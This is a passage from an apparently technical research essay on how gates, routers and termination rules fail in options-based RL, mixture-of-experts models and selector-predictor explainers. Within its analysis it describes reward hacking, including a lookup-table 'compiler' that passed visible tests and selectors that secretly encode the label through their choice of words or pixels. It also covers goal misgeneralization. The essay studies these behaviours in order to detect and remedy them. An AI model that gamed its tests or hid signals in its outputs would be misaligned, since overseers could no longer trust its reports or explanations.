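With one option, the copy that explored needed only half as many steps as the other within ten episodes. The copies were identical at the fork, so the random moves must have caused the difference. The failure also occurred in two continuous versions of the task with neural networks, where agents with one option averaged over 970 steps near the end of training. Random moves reduced this to 299 and 250, and a bonus for keeping the policy's probabilities spread out reduced it to 207 and 156.

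This lock-in is a failure of the components, not of the gate. It did the most harm with a single option, because the gate had no alternative. Adding options didn't improve the individual options. When Liu and Jing gave the agent a reward of −1 for every step instead of a reward at the goal, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the options failed in different cells, so with eight there was nearly always one that worked.

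### When a good option exists and the gate picks a bad one

Liu and Jing measured the gate's own errors separately by checking, for every cell, whether the policy over options would pick a necrotic option even though another option had a good move. They did this on the task with a penalty for every step, in a version where the agent often jumped to a random cell.

| Number of options | Every option is necrotic | A good option exists, but the gate picks a necrotic one | The gate picks a good option |
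|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% |

Since a typical option is necrotic in about 59% of cells, picking one at random would give a good option about 41% of the time. With eight options, the trained gate picked a good one 53% of the time, while a perfect gate could have done so 96% of the time. The agent still improved as options were added, but the gate left most of the benefit unused.

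These errors are close to conditional regret but not identical to it. A good option in this sense isn't always the best choice, because it can lead to a cell where every option is necrotic. Liu and Jing also don't show that too little exploration caused the gate's errors. The policy over options did try alternatives, since it picked at random 10% of the time. But with eight options and 103 cells, it had 824 values to estimate, and it may have had too little data on many of them.

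### A termination rule that blocks exploration

The policy over options chooses only when the current option ends, so the termination rule can prevent exploration. Training favours continuing an option that seems worth more than choosing again. Liu and Jing prove that such a rule can keep the gate on a bad option forever.

Their proof uses a policy over options that explores by optimism. It adds a bonus to each option's average reward, and the bonus grows slowly for as long as the option goes untried. The termination rule ignores this bonus and compares only the averages. (If both used the same values, the rule would end every option after one step and block nothing.)

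In the example, the good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while the bad option always gives 1/2. Each option has two actions with the same reward distribution, and the agent starts by trying all four actions once. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so its average is 0 while the bad option's is 1/2. As the bonus grows, the policy over options would switch to the good option, but the termination rule continues with the bad one because its average is higher. The agent never gets the data that would correct its estimate of the good option.

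Each further step costs 1/4 on average. In bandit problems, regret usually means the total loss over all steps compared with always making the best choice. Averaged over lucky and unlucky starts, the regret after $T$ steps with this termination rule is at least

$$\frac{1}{16} \cdot \frac{1}{4}\,(T-2) = \frac{T-2}{64},$$

which grows linearly. If options end after every step, it is at most $64 \ln T + 2.2$. After a million steps, the regret is at least 15,600 with the rule and at most about 890 without it. The components can't be the cause, since all the actions within an option are equally good.

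Starting a new episode doesn't always help. Liu and Jing construct a two-step task in which every episode has to begin with the bad option, so the agent gets stuck again each time. But the theorem is about the worst case, and the rule can also prevent needless exploration. If the current option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, the rule keeps the agent from repeatedly returning to the worse one.

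Liu and Jing compared learned termination with forcing every option to end after one step. In the original grid world with a reward only at the goal, they counted steps over the last 100 training episodes. With two options, learned termination needed 12% to 24% fewer steps under all five kinds of disturbance. With four options, the difference was within 5% either way. With eight, learned termination needed 11% to 37% more steps.

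This pattern fits the idea that blocking exploration does more harm when there are more options to explore. The results don't test the theorem directly, because the agents explored by picking options at random 10% of the time rather than by optimism. The step counts also include steps spent exploring during training. When Liu and Jing switched to a penalty for every step and evaluated the trained agents, they found no clear difference between the two kinds of termination at any number of options. In the experiments with neural networks, neither kind was consistently better.

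### What exploration costs

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the router. *Switch Transformers* compared always picking the top expert with three kinds of randomness: sampling an expert from the router's probabilities, randomly deleting parts of the router's input, and multiplying that input by small random factors. Multiplying by random factors worked best. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added noise to the router scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. More noise changed more of the selected experts and generally spread the load more evenly. This shows that noise makes a model use other experts, but not that the router learns to pick better ones.

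*Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the number of experts run in some layers between 6 and 10 during training, instead of keeping it at 8, so experts just below the usual cut-off sometimes ran. When this model and an ordinarily trained one both ran 8 experts, their top expert differed for 13.6% of tokens. Putting the router from the varied training into the ordinary model improved that model's benchmark scores, even though its experts stayed the same. The ordinary router therefore seems to have left better choices untried. This is only indirect evidence of conditional regret, because the comparison used benchmark scores rather than the training loss.

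Sampling experts from the router's own probabilities is another way to explore. *Principled Top-k Selection for Language Models with Hybrid Gradients* (2026) reports that a method of this kind beat its baselines with 8 to 128 experts, but only in small models with one or two expert layers. However, a router that puts most of its probability on a few experts rarely samples the others. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) suggests that this may be why routers trained with REINFORCE and similar methods did badly in deeper networks. Changing how REINFORCE picked components made it behave more like methods that estimate each component's value. But as the paper describes it, the change added extra picks of the component that looked best, not random ones, so the experiment doesn't show that more randomness would help.

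Any exploration sends some inputs to worse components. If the ideal toy gate picked at random 10% of the time, it would pick the wrong component for 5% of inputs, and the average loss would rise from 0.10 to 0.145. Designers can remove the randomness after training, but by then the components have also trained on inputs that don't suit them. *Routing Networks* warns about this interference. In Liu and Jing's task with a penalty for every step, agents that explored within their options took 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight. Spreading a fixed amount of training over eight options left each one worse.

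Fully random routing gives every component the same chance to learn, but no gate chooses between them. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found that some trained gates were not much better than random routing. With two experts, the gates' average confidence settled at around 0.55 to 0.60, close to the 0.5 of a random choice, both with and without a balancing loss.

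Optimism directs exploration towards choices with little data and reduces it as evidence accumulates. This requires some record of how often the gate has tried each choice in similar situations, which is hard to keep when nearly every token has a different representation. *Faster, Smaller, and Smarter* (2025) makes this easier by choosing how to merge the experts for a whole task. Its router groups the possible merges into regions, counts how often it has tried each region, and divides a region once there is enough data on it.

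Load balancing gets neglected experts to run more often, but it doesn't compare experts on the same token. A router that assigned tokens to experts at random would also balance the load. In *Routing in Gradient Space*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of text classification tasks and measured the extent to which each expert's training came from a single task. Balancing losses evened out the load but left this measure almost unchanged. A different auxiliary loss, which rewards the router for grouping examples whose gradients point in similar directions, raised the measure and increased accuracy by about one percentage point.

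Yoon and colleagues propose supplying the missing comparison during training by running a sampled alternative on some tokens and including its loss. Testing one alternative set of experts at one layer, for 1% of tokens, would add at most about 1% to forward-pass computation. But in a model with 48 expert layers, each router would get a comparison on only about one token in 5,000. Nobody has shown that this would be enough, and Yoon and colleagues leave open whether such a method is practical for pre-training.

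### A mistake that sustains itself

Too little exploration sustains itself, so it can look like a successful hack. Training reinforces a hack that scores well, which makes the hack more common. An option that commits to a bad move keeps making it, and a gate that never tries B keeps picking A. But the gate fails test 1 because training scores it only on the shared objective, so it has no separate signal to exploit.

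The termination rule compares estimated values, which are measurements of the shared objective. It is a harder case because one could regard those estimates as a proxy. In Liu and Jing's example, the gate gets locked in because it strictly follows wrong estimates, which are higher for the bad option even though its true value is lower. A few more tries of the good option would probably correct the estimates without any change to the reward.

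The fork experiment shows the same thing for the options' own policies, which would fail test 4. Random moves repaired the behaviour without any change to the reward or the learning rule. More exploration would not have helped with the lookup-table compiler, because AIDE had already tried the genuine compiler and rejected it. Exploration may even have done harm there, since a search that never found the lookup table could not have selected it.

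## Distribution shift between training and use

A gate with no regret on its training inputs can still fail in use if the inputs change. This can happen even if every premise holds except premise 5, that what is best in training remains best in use.

### A cue that stops working

A toy gate sorts inputs by length, sending long ones to A and short ones to B. In training, every type 1 input was long and every type 2 input was short, so the gate has the same average loss, 0.10, as one that sorts by type.

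Now suppose that after training, type 1 inputs are short and type 2 inputs are long. The gate sends every input to the wrong component, and the average loss rises from 0.1 to 1.0. The components are as good as before, and A would still have a loss of 0.1 on type 1 inputs if the gate sent them there.

The cue doesn't have to reverse completely to do damage. If length still marks the type correctly for a share $c$ of the inputs, the loss is

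$$0.1\,c + 1.0\,(1-c) = 1 - 0.9\,c.$$

At $c = 0.5$ the length gate's loss is 0.55, the same as tossing a coin. A gate that always picks A has a loss of 0.28, so it beats the length gate when $c$ is below 0.8.

Such mistakes raise the loss more when the components are specialised. The generalist version of A, with a loss of 0.25 on everything, did worse in training than the two specialists. But its loss doesn't depend on gating, so a change in the cue can't raise it, and it beats the specialists once $c$ falls below about 0.83.

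Other shifts do not raise the length gate's loss. If type 2 inputs became 80% of the total but stayed short, its loss would still be 0.10, while the loss of a gate that always picks A would rise to 0.82.

### Why the gate can fail when the components don't

A shared loss constrains the gate and the components only on the training inputs. Their behavior on other inputs depends partly on what information each receives. In a text classifier with a selector and a predictor, the selector reads the whole text and the predictor reads only the selected fragment, so a change elsewhere in the text can mislead the selector even if it leaves that fragment intact. In a mixture-of-experts language model, a layer's router and experts receive the same representation. But *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (Su, Yang et al., 2025) points out that this representation depends on the routing in earlier layers, so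 one bad routing choice can lead to others.

A standard router also has much less capacity than an expert, because it scores each expert with a linear function of the representation, while an expert is a non-linear network with far more parameters. If a linear function can recover an input's length but not its type, the router will learn to use length, even if the experts could tell the types apart. A simple gate doesn't always generalise worse, though, because the simple rule may be correct.

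The training signals also differ, because an expert's gradient shows how its output should change, while a router's gradient compares only the experts that ran. Once the length gate sends every training input to the right component, further comparisons can't train it to distinguish length from type. Meanwhile, A gets better at type 1 inputs and may never train on type 2, so it is unprepared for the type 2 inputs that the gate later sends it by mistake.

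### Telling a gate failure from a component failure

The decisive check is to route the new inputs correctly and measure the loss again. If the loss returns to its old level, the fault lies in the gate. Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the loss on the new inputs with the trained gate, $L^*_{\text{new}}$ the loss on them with correct routing, and $L_{\text{train}}$ the loss in training, where the gate had no regret. Then

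$$L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{L_{\text{new}} - L^*_{\text{new}}}_{\text{due to the gate}} + \underbrace{L^*_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}}}_{\text{due to the components}}.$$

The first part is the gate's conditional regret on the new inputs. The table shows the formula applied to three changes in the toy example. One is a switch to an unfamiliar style in which each component's loss on its own type is 0.6.

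| What changes after training | Loss with the trained gate | Loss with correct routing | Due to the gate | Due to the components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length marks the opposite type | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The style is unfamiliar | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The "correct" component is the one with the lowest expected loss on the new inputs, which may not be the one the designers intended. To avoid hindsight, one should identify this component for each kind of input using half of the new data, then measure the loss on the other half.

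The check shows where the fault is, but not that retraining could fix it. If the gate's design can't distinguish the two types when length is unreliable, no amount of new data will bring the loss back to 0.10.

### Rerouting a language model while it runs

A language model in use gets no feedback on its routing, so Su and colleagues' method learns from the text that the model already has. In each expert layer, they add an adjustable number $\delta_i$ to the router's score for expert $i$. These numbers start at zero. Before the model answers, five steps of gradient descent adjust them to lower the loss on the prompt:

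$$\min_{\delta}\ -\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \log p\big(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i;\ \delta\big),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far. The model then writes 128 tokens with the adjusted scores, and the procedure repeats on the longer text. The experts and the router's own weights stay frozen, and the method never uses the right answer.

Su and colleagues tested three models on five benchmarks of programming, mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows accuracy on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and average accuracy across all five benchmarks.

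| | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, rerouted | Average, original | Average, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50.6% | 54.3% | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| OLMoE | 28.7% | 34.2% | 33.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 40.2% | 47.0% | 41.8% | 43.7% |

The gains on HumanEval are 6 to 11 more problems solved. They are evidence that the same experts could be routed better, and that the model could find the better routing without the answers. C3PO also adjusts routing for each question, but it needs a store of solved questions. With a store of 100, it lowered the average score for two of the three models in this comparison.

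These results don't show that distribution shift caused the bad routing, although Su and colleagues present their method as a response to it. They used standard benchmarks and didn't measure how far each one is from the models' training data. If shift were the cause, rerouting should help more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. The added numbers also let the router score the same representation differently in different texts, which an ordinary router can't do, so some of the gain may come from a more flexible gate.

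One experiment varied the context by putting examples from unrelated fields before the task, such as mathematics before programming. The rerouted model did better than the original with these examples, but it also did better with examples from the same field. The method therefore tolerates a change of subject, but the experiment doesn't show that the change misled the router.

The gains also depend on how the method treats different layers. The successful version takes larger steps in layers where the router's probabilities are more concentrated. Adjusting all layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite equally gave an average of 50.7%, and adjusting randomly chosen layers gave 49.8%. Both are slightly below the original model's average, so lowering the loss on the prompt doesn't reliably produce better answers.

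Training Li's reweighting network on Wikipedia improved it on Wikipedia but made it slightly worse on web text, which is more direct evidence that a learned gate may not transfer.

### When two programs route the same token differently

The conditions a router operates under can also change within training. In reinforcement learning for language models, one program usually generates the replies and another computes the updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs may add numbers in a different order, so rounding makes their results differ slightly. These differences tend to stay small in an ordinary network, but in a mixture of experts they can change which of two nearly tied experts runs.

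Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routers choose different experts for the same text in training and generation. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the program used for generation, then ran the same text through the training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens were sent to a different expert in at least one layer.

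RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, gives an example in which a token runs through experts 2 and 7 during generation but through experts 2 and 8 during training. The update changes expert 8, which had no part in producing the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged.

Swapping experts does a different kind of harm from a broken length cue. Yoon and colleagues found that the choice of experts hardly matters on most tokens, so a swap may add little or no conditional regret. But the update is then computed for a slightly different policy from the one that earned the reward, so premise 2 is false as well.

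Ma and colleagues proposed a remedy called rollout routing replay. The generating program records the set of experts it used for each token, $S_{\text{gen}}$, and the training program has to use the same set. It still computes the weights from its own scores $s_i$:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S_{\text{gen}}} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in S_{\text{gen}},$$

so the router continues to receive a gradient.

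Replay resembles the correct-routing check because it fixes the choice of experts and changes nothing else. The researchers measured the mismatch between the two programs' token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree exactly. The divergence was 0.0015 without replay, 0.00075 with it, and 0.00064 in a smaller model without experts. Replay removed almost 90% of the excess over the model without experts. The two models differ in other ways, but this is good evidence that routing caused most of the extra mismatch.

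It also prevented collapse, a sharp drop in performance from which training doesn't recover. The table shows the best average score of each GRPO run on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Updates per batch of replies | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 48.8%, collapsed at step 120 | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 62.2%, collapsed at step 60 | 71.8% |
| Base | 1 | 61.7%, collapsed at step 105 | 70.7% |

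None of the runs with replay collapsed within 180 steps, but methods that do not alter the routing achieved much of the same improvement. In the first setting, GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares policies over whole replies instead of single tokens, reached 66.8% without collapsing. In the third, Ma and colleagues got 69.2% with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probabilities in the training and generating programs, up to a limit.

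### Later tests of routing replay

Other groups found smaller and less consistent benefits. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with one update per batch and found that replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve performance. Without a correction for the ratio of probabilities, training collapsed quickly even with replay.

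They suggest that their results differ from those of Ma and colleagues because Ma and colleagues used short runs and more precise numbers for generation. Their own generating program used 8-bit numbers, which makes the mismatch larger.

The results changed when Zheng and colleagues made several updates from each batch. The later updates use replies generated before the earlier updates changed the policy. Training then needed both replay and clipping, which ignores tokens whose probability has already moved too far. With two updates per batch, replaying the choices the training program had made before the first update worked better, but with four or eight, replaying the generating program's choices worked better.

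The proposed explanation for this pattern is a trade-off between stability and bias. Replay makes the updates more stable, but it also trains the policy with experts that the current router might not pick, which biases training towards a slightly different policy. When the replies are fresh, this bias can outweigh the gain in stability.

In other studies, a smaller mismatch did not always improve performance. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) found that replay reduced the mismatch by about 38% in two training systems, but the rewards followed the same curve with and without replay.

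Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, tested replay in asynchronous training, where generation and training run at the same time. They sent new weights to the generating program either after every update or after every eighth one. The table shows the best scores on AIME 2024.

| | Every update, without replay | Every update, with replay | Every eighth, without replay | Every eighth, with replay |
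|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.3% | 31.8% | 30.2% | 29.6% |
| GSPO | 32.3% | 34.0% | 31.5% | 33.1% |

When new weights came only after every eighth update, both methods eventually collapsed without replay, so the best scores understate the risk of leaving it out. Yang and colleagues also designed a version of GSPO to limit stale updates. It had the highest scores in the study, and replay added 1.7 and 2.1 points to them.

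RadixArk expects replay to have only a limited effect in asynchronous training, because many other things also contribute to the mismatch. It left replay off when it trained GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model.

*Router Drift Control* proposes filtering replies instead of replaying their routes. For each reply, it compares how often the two programs used each expert in each layer. It drops the 8% of replies with the largest differences and trains on the rest using the current router's choices. The table shows the best accuracy on AIME 2024, then the accuracy on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

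| | GRPO | GRPO with replay | GRPO with ratio correction | GRPO with ratio correction and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 77.7%, 61.2% | 74.9%, 63.0% | 80.0%, 66.1% | 78.5%, 73.9% |
| 4 updates per batch | 62.2%, 46.3% | 69.9%, 55.2% | 70.6%, 61.3% | 71.5%, 68.1% |
| 16 updates per batch | 53.4%, 61.1% | 61.0%, 53.1% | 70.6%, 78.2% | 77.0%, 86.1% |
| Asynchronous | 63.4%, 46.9% | 68.7%, 53.9% | 65.0%, 53.7% | 71.2%, 53.0% |

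Replay lowered the AIME score by 2.8 points with one update per batch and the ZebraLogic score by 8 points with 16 updates per batch. It raised scores by 1.8 to 8.9 points in the other six comparisons. The ratio correction alone did better than replay in every test except the asynchronous ones.

In asynchronous training, the filter's average over AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 was 4.5 points higher than replay's, but the comparison is unfair to replay because only the filter ran with the ratio correction. Adding the filter to the ratio correction raised the average by 5.5 points. The experiments don't include a run that drops 8% of replies at random, so they can't show that routing differences are a good way to choose which replies to drop. The measure also misses some differences. If the two programs swap the experts for two tokens in the same reply, each expert's total stays the same and the measured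 difference is zero.

### A wrong rule or a wrong goal

The video-game agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a coin is a classic example of goal misgeneralization. When they moved the coin from its usual place at the right-hand end of the level, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but went to that end instead of to the coin.

Like this agent, the length gate learned a rule that training could not distinguish from the intended one. But the agent makes different moves in different levels, depending on the obstacles, and they all lead to the same outcome. The gate makes one choice for each input and doesn't adjust it to bring anything about. "It sorts by length" fully describes its behaviour, and attributing a goal to it wouldn't help predict what it does next.

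Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a model to represent its goal internally, so "sort inputs by length" could count as the gate's goal. Almost any consistent mistake would then qualify as goal misgeneralization. It is more useful to require that the supposed goal predict the gate's choices where a simple rule would fail.

A policy over options can meet this standard. Suppose an agent has options for walking, jumping and climbing, and its gate learned to combine them to reach the right-hand end. If a wall blocks the usual path and the gate finds another sequence of options to get there, the gate is pursuing the right-hand end in a meaningful sense. The correct-routing check can then locate the problem by using the same options with a gate that heads for the coin. If the agent reaches the coin, the options are capable enough and the fault lies in the original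 gate.

At the other extreme, routing differences caused by rounding are mere error, because a near tie can go either way and the choices don't consistently favour any outcome. The same is true when a length gate splits inputs of medium length haphazardly between A and B.

### Applying the four tests

The length gate was scored only on the shared loss during training, so it fails test 1 if that loss is the standard. However, one could treat the training loss as a proxy for the loss in use, and then use the tests to compare the two.

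| Gate | Loss in training | Loss after the cue reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Sorts by length | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Sorts by type | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Moving from the first gate to the second lowers the loss in training but raises the loss in use, so the two losses are hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition. The length gate also passes test 2, because no gate has a lower loss in training.

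The answer to Test 3 is less clear. Training the first gate into the second does harm and training it into the third does good, but both reach the same training loss, so selecting for low loss favours neither. In the compiler case, by contrast, the lookup table scored higher than the genuine compiler on the visible tests, so selecting for that score favoured the worse program.

Test 4 distinguishes distribution shift from poor gradients, local optima and too little exploration. A better optimiser of the same loss on the same data wouldn't help, because the length gate already has the lowest loss it can get. The gate needs training inputs for which length and type disagree. If they made up 2% of the training inputs, the length gate's training loss would be 0.118 instead of 0.10, and training would favour sorting by type. Adding these inputs changes the objective only if the objective includes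 the choice of inputs. Shah and colleagues repaired their shield-collecting agent in a similar way, by lengthening the training episodes and keeping the same reward.

The mismatch between the program that generates replies and the program that trains on them fails tests 1 and 4. Training scores the router only on the reward, and the proposed remedies change how the updates use the replies while leaving what is rewarded the same. Replay can introduce its own bias by training experts that the current router would no longer pick.

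## When gate and policy jointly satisfy a flawed objective

If the shared loss doesn't measure what the designers want, premise 6 is false, and a system can reach the lowest possible loss while still doing something they didn't want. The tests for reward hacking then apply to the whole system, with the designers' intention as the standard and the shared loss as the possible proxy.

### A selector that signals the answer

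People train a selector and a predictor together to find which words justify a prediction. But the shared loss usually measures only how accurate the prediction is and how few words the selector passes on, so the selector can lower the loss by using its choice of words as a code for the answer.

Suppose there are four equally common reviews, each two words long:

| Review | Correct label | Word passed on | Prediction |
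|---|---|---|---|
| very good | positive | very | positive |
| not bad | positive | not | positive |
| very bad | negative | bad | negative |
| not good | negative | good | negative |

No single word reveals the label, since each appears in one positive and one negative review. But the selector reads both words, so it can send the predictor the first word of a positive review and the second word of a negative one. The predictor learns that "very" and "not" mean positive and that "good" and "bad" mean negative. It gets every label right, but the system gives the word "good" as its explanation for calling "not good" negative.

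If the loss includes a penalty of 0.1 per word, it favours such codes over any honest selection:

| What the selector passes on | Prediction loss | Word penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always the first word | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Both words | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| First word if positive, second if negative | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| First word if positive, nothing if negative | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

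Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove a general version of this result. They consider a selector that picks features of an input, such as words or pixels, with a penalty that rises with the number selected. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as possible labels, the best joint solution never selects more than one feature per input. When the label is uncertain, the selector can also encode the uncertainty.

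### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues tested two published methods, L2X and INVASE, on images of handwritten digits. To detect codes, they trained a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. A random selection can't carry a code, so the evaluator could learn only from the pixels themselves.

Their remedy, REAL-X, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns from random selections, and its selector learns to pick pixels that help this predictor. They also built a control, BASE-X, which has the same gradient estimator and penalty as REAL-X but trains the predictor on the pixels its selector picks.

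| | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with the separate evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's selector was recognising the digit and signalling it through the position of the pixel it chose. The evaluator rarely saw so few pixels in training, so its 11.4% accuracy may be a little low, but one pixel could not identify ten digits with 96% accuracy unless the choice of pixel encoded the digit.

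The same thing happened with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected areas were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08, and the other three ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a blood test for heart damage. If the result is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts the patient's risk, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can use the test result to choose the right image and pass on only that image. The predictor can then infer the result from which image it gets, so the explanation omits the test even though the prediction depends on it. On artificial data with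 such a feature, the three jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, while REAL-X selected it for every input.

Retraining a predictor on the selected features wouldn't expose a code, because the new predictor could learn it too. *Don't be fooled* (2023) gives the same warning about evaluations that use retrained models.

### Later work on label-encoding selectors

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a case in which the selector's whole explanation for a positive beer review was a full stop. They say they picked this example deliberately. They also trained a predictor on a random 10% of each review, and it labelled about 95% of its training reviews correctly. A predictor trained on full reviews labelled only about 58% of the same fragments correctly. They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

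This experiment is weaker evidence of a code than the single pixels are. The first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may have memorised its training data. The second had never trained on fragments, so its 58% may understate how much they reveal. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues train an attacker to find text that pushes the predictor towards the wrong label, then train the predictor to favour no label for that text.

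Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, give a formal test for codes. With $x_S$ for the values of the selected features and $y$ for the label, a selector has no label leakage if

$$p(y \mid x_S) = p(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the selector chose } S).$$

In the two-word example, the word "good" alone leaves the label at 50/50, but knowing that the selector chose it makes a negative label certain. Oosterhuis and colleagues also define feature leakage, in which the choice reveals the values of features that the selector left out. They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values of the selected features.

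By this standard, REAL-X leaks too. For a problem with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best trade-off between accuracy and number of features that is possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all beat it, so all four must leak. REAL-X's predictor can't learn a code, but its selector still sees every feature before choosing, so it can pick the ones that push the predictor towards the right answer.

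Their own method, SUWR, reveals features in steps, and each step depends only on what earlier steps have revealed, so the first choice must be made without seeing any of the input. This requirement is strict enough to rule out a person reading a whole review and underlining the most telling sentence, because that choice depends on the other sentences too. The radiologists' preference for REAL-X suggests that leakage in this sense doesn't always make an explanation worthless.

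Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, list this problem separately from interlocking, in which the selector and predictor get stuck at a higher loss than they could reach. They train the classifier only on full texts, so it never learns from the selections and can't learn a code. But because the classifier reads the full text, their method can't guarantee that the unselected words played no part in its answer.

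### Options that end at once

The other case comes from reinforcement learning with options. Designers usually want options that last several steps, but training termination rules on return tends to produce options that end immediately.

Let $Q(s,o)$ be the expected return from continuing option $o$ in state $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return from ending it and letting the policy over options choose again. If that policy always picks the best option, then $V(s) = \max_{o'} Q(s,o')$. The advantage of continuing is therefore never positive:

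$$A(s,o) = Q(s,o) - \max_{o'} Q(s,o') \leq 0.$$

Training changes $\beta(s,o)$, the probability of ending option $o$ in state $s$, in proportion to $-A(s,o)$, where $A$ is the advantage. No update makes an option less likely to end. If two options are worth 5.1 and 5.0, their advantages are 0 and −0.1, so the update makes the second option more likely to end and leaves the first unchanged.

Value estimates also fluctuate during training, so even a good option will sometimes look second best. Each time this happens, its probability of ending rises, and nothing brings it back down. If the policy over options picks at random 10% of the time, $V(s)$ falls to 5.095 and the better option's advantage becomes +0.005. Training then pushes slightly towards continuing the better option, but 19 times as strongly towards ending the worse one.

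Ending an option needn't reduce the return, because the policy over options can pick the same one again. Liu and Jing prove that if the termination rule and the policy over options use the same values, the rule that training moves toward behaves exactly like one that ends every option after one step. (If only the policy over options explores, the rule can block exploration.) The proof fits their results in the grid world with a per-step penalty, where learned termination and one-step options did about equally well.

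Training removes long options because of the one-sided update. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) explains their disappearance by pointing out that an agent can behave optimally with single actions alone, but this shows only that long options are unnecessary for a high return.

### The deliberation cost

Harb and colleagues responded by charging the agent a deliberation cost, $\eta$, whenever an option ends. Their reasoning is that choosing an option takes computation, so an agent with limited resources should do it rarely. With $r_t$ for the task's reward at step $t$, $c_t$ for whether an option ends there, and $\gamma$ for a factor just below 1 that gives later steps less weight, training now maximises

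$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \eta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The second term is a new objective that replaces $A(s,o)$ with $A(s,o) + \eta$ in the termination update. If $\eta$ is 0.2, this raises the value for the option worth 5.0 from −0.1 to +0.1, so training makes the option last longer even though switching would raise the return by 0.1.

Harb and colleagues tested the cost on four Atari video games. Without it, the probability of ending an option rose quickly to 100%. With it, options in the maze game Amidar lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction.

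The cost also affected the scores, although not consistently. In Asterix, the agent scored 1,950 without a cost and between 700 and 8,700 with one, depending on the settings. In Hero, it scored 2,625 without a cost and between 0 and 20,100 with one. In both games, the agent scored higher with a cost than without one in eight of the nine settings. One-step options can in principle reach the best possible return, but an agent that ends up with them may learn less well.

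Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025) varied a similar penalty for a simulated robot in a four-room maze (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*). The table shows averages over five runs.

| Penalty | Steps per option | Shortest path to the goal | Training steps until learning levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 31.4 | 92,000 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 32.0 | 113,000 |
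| 0.03 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 118,000 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 33.8 | 240,000 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 50.4 | 501,000 |

A small penalty made options about five times as long with almost no effect on the path. Large penalties made the path much longer, although this may partly reflect unfinished training, since the runs stopped at about 500,000 steps. The effect on learning speed is less certain. In another experiment, forcing every option to end after one step increased the training steps needed to learn from about 118,000 to 173,000.

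Designers have to choose the size of the cost by hand. Klissarov and colleagues found that it improved results on most of their simulated walking tasks, but a higher cost did not reliably improve them more. Liu and Jing regard the cost as a stopgap because it restrains the termination rule without removing the pressure to end options. That criticism is fair if designers care only about return, but if they want lasting options for their own sake, return alone is an incomplete objective and needs another term.

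### Exploitation and indifference

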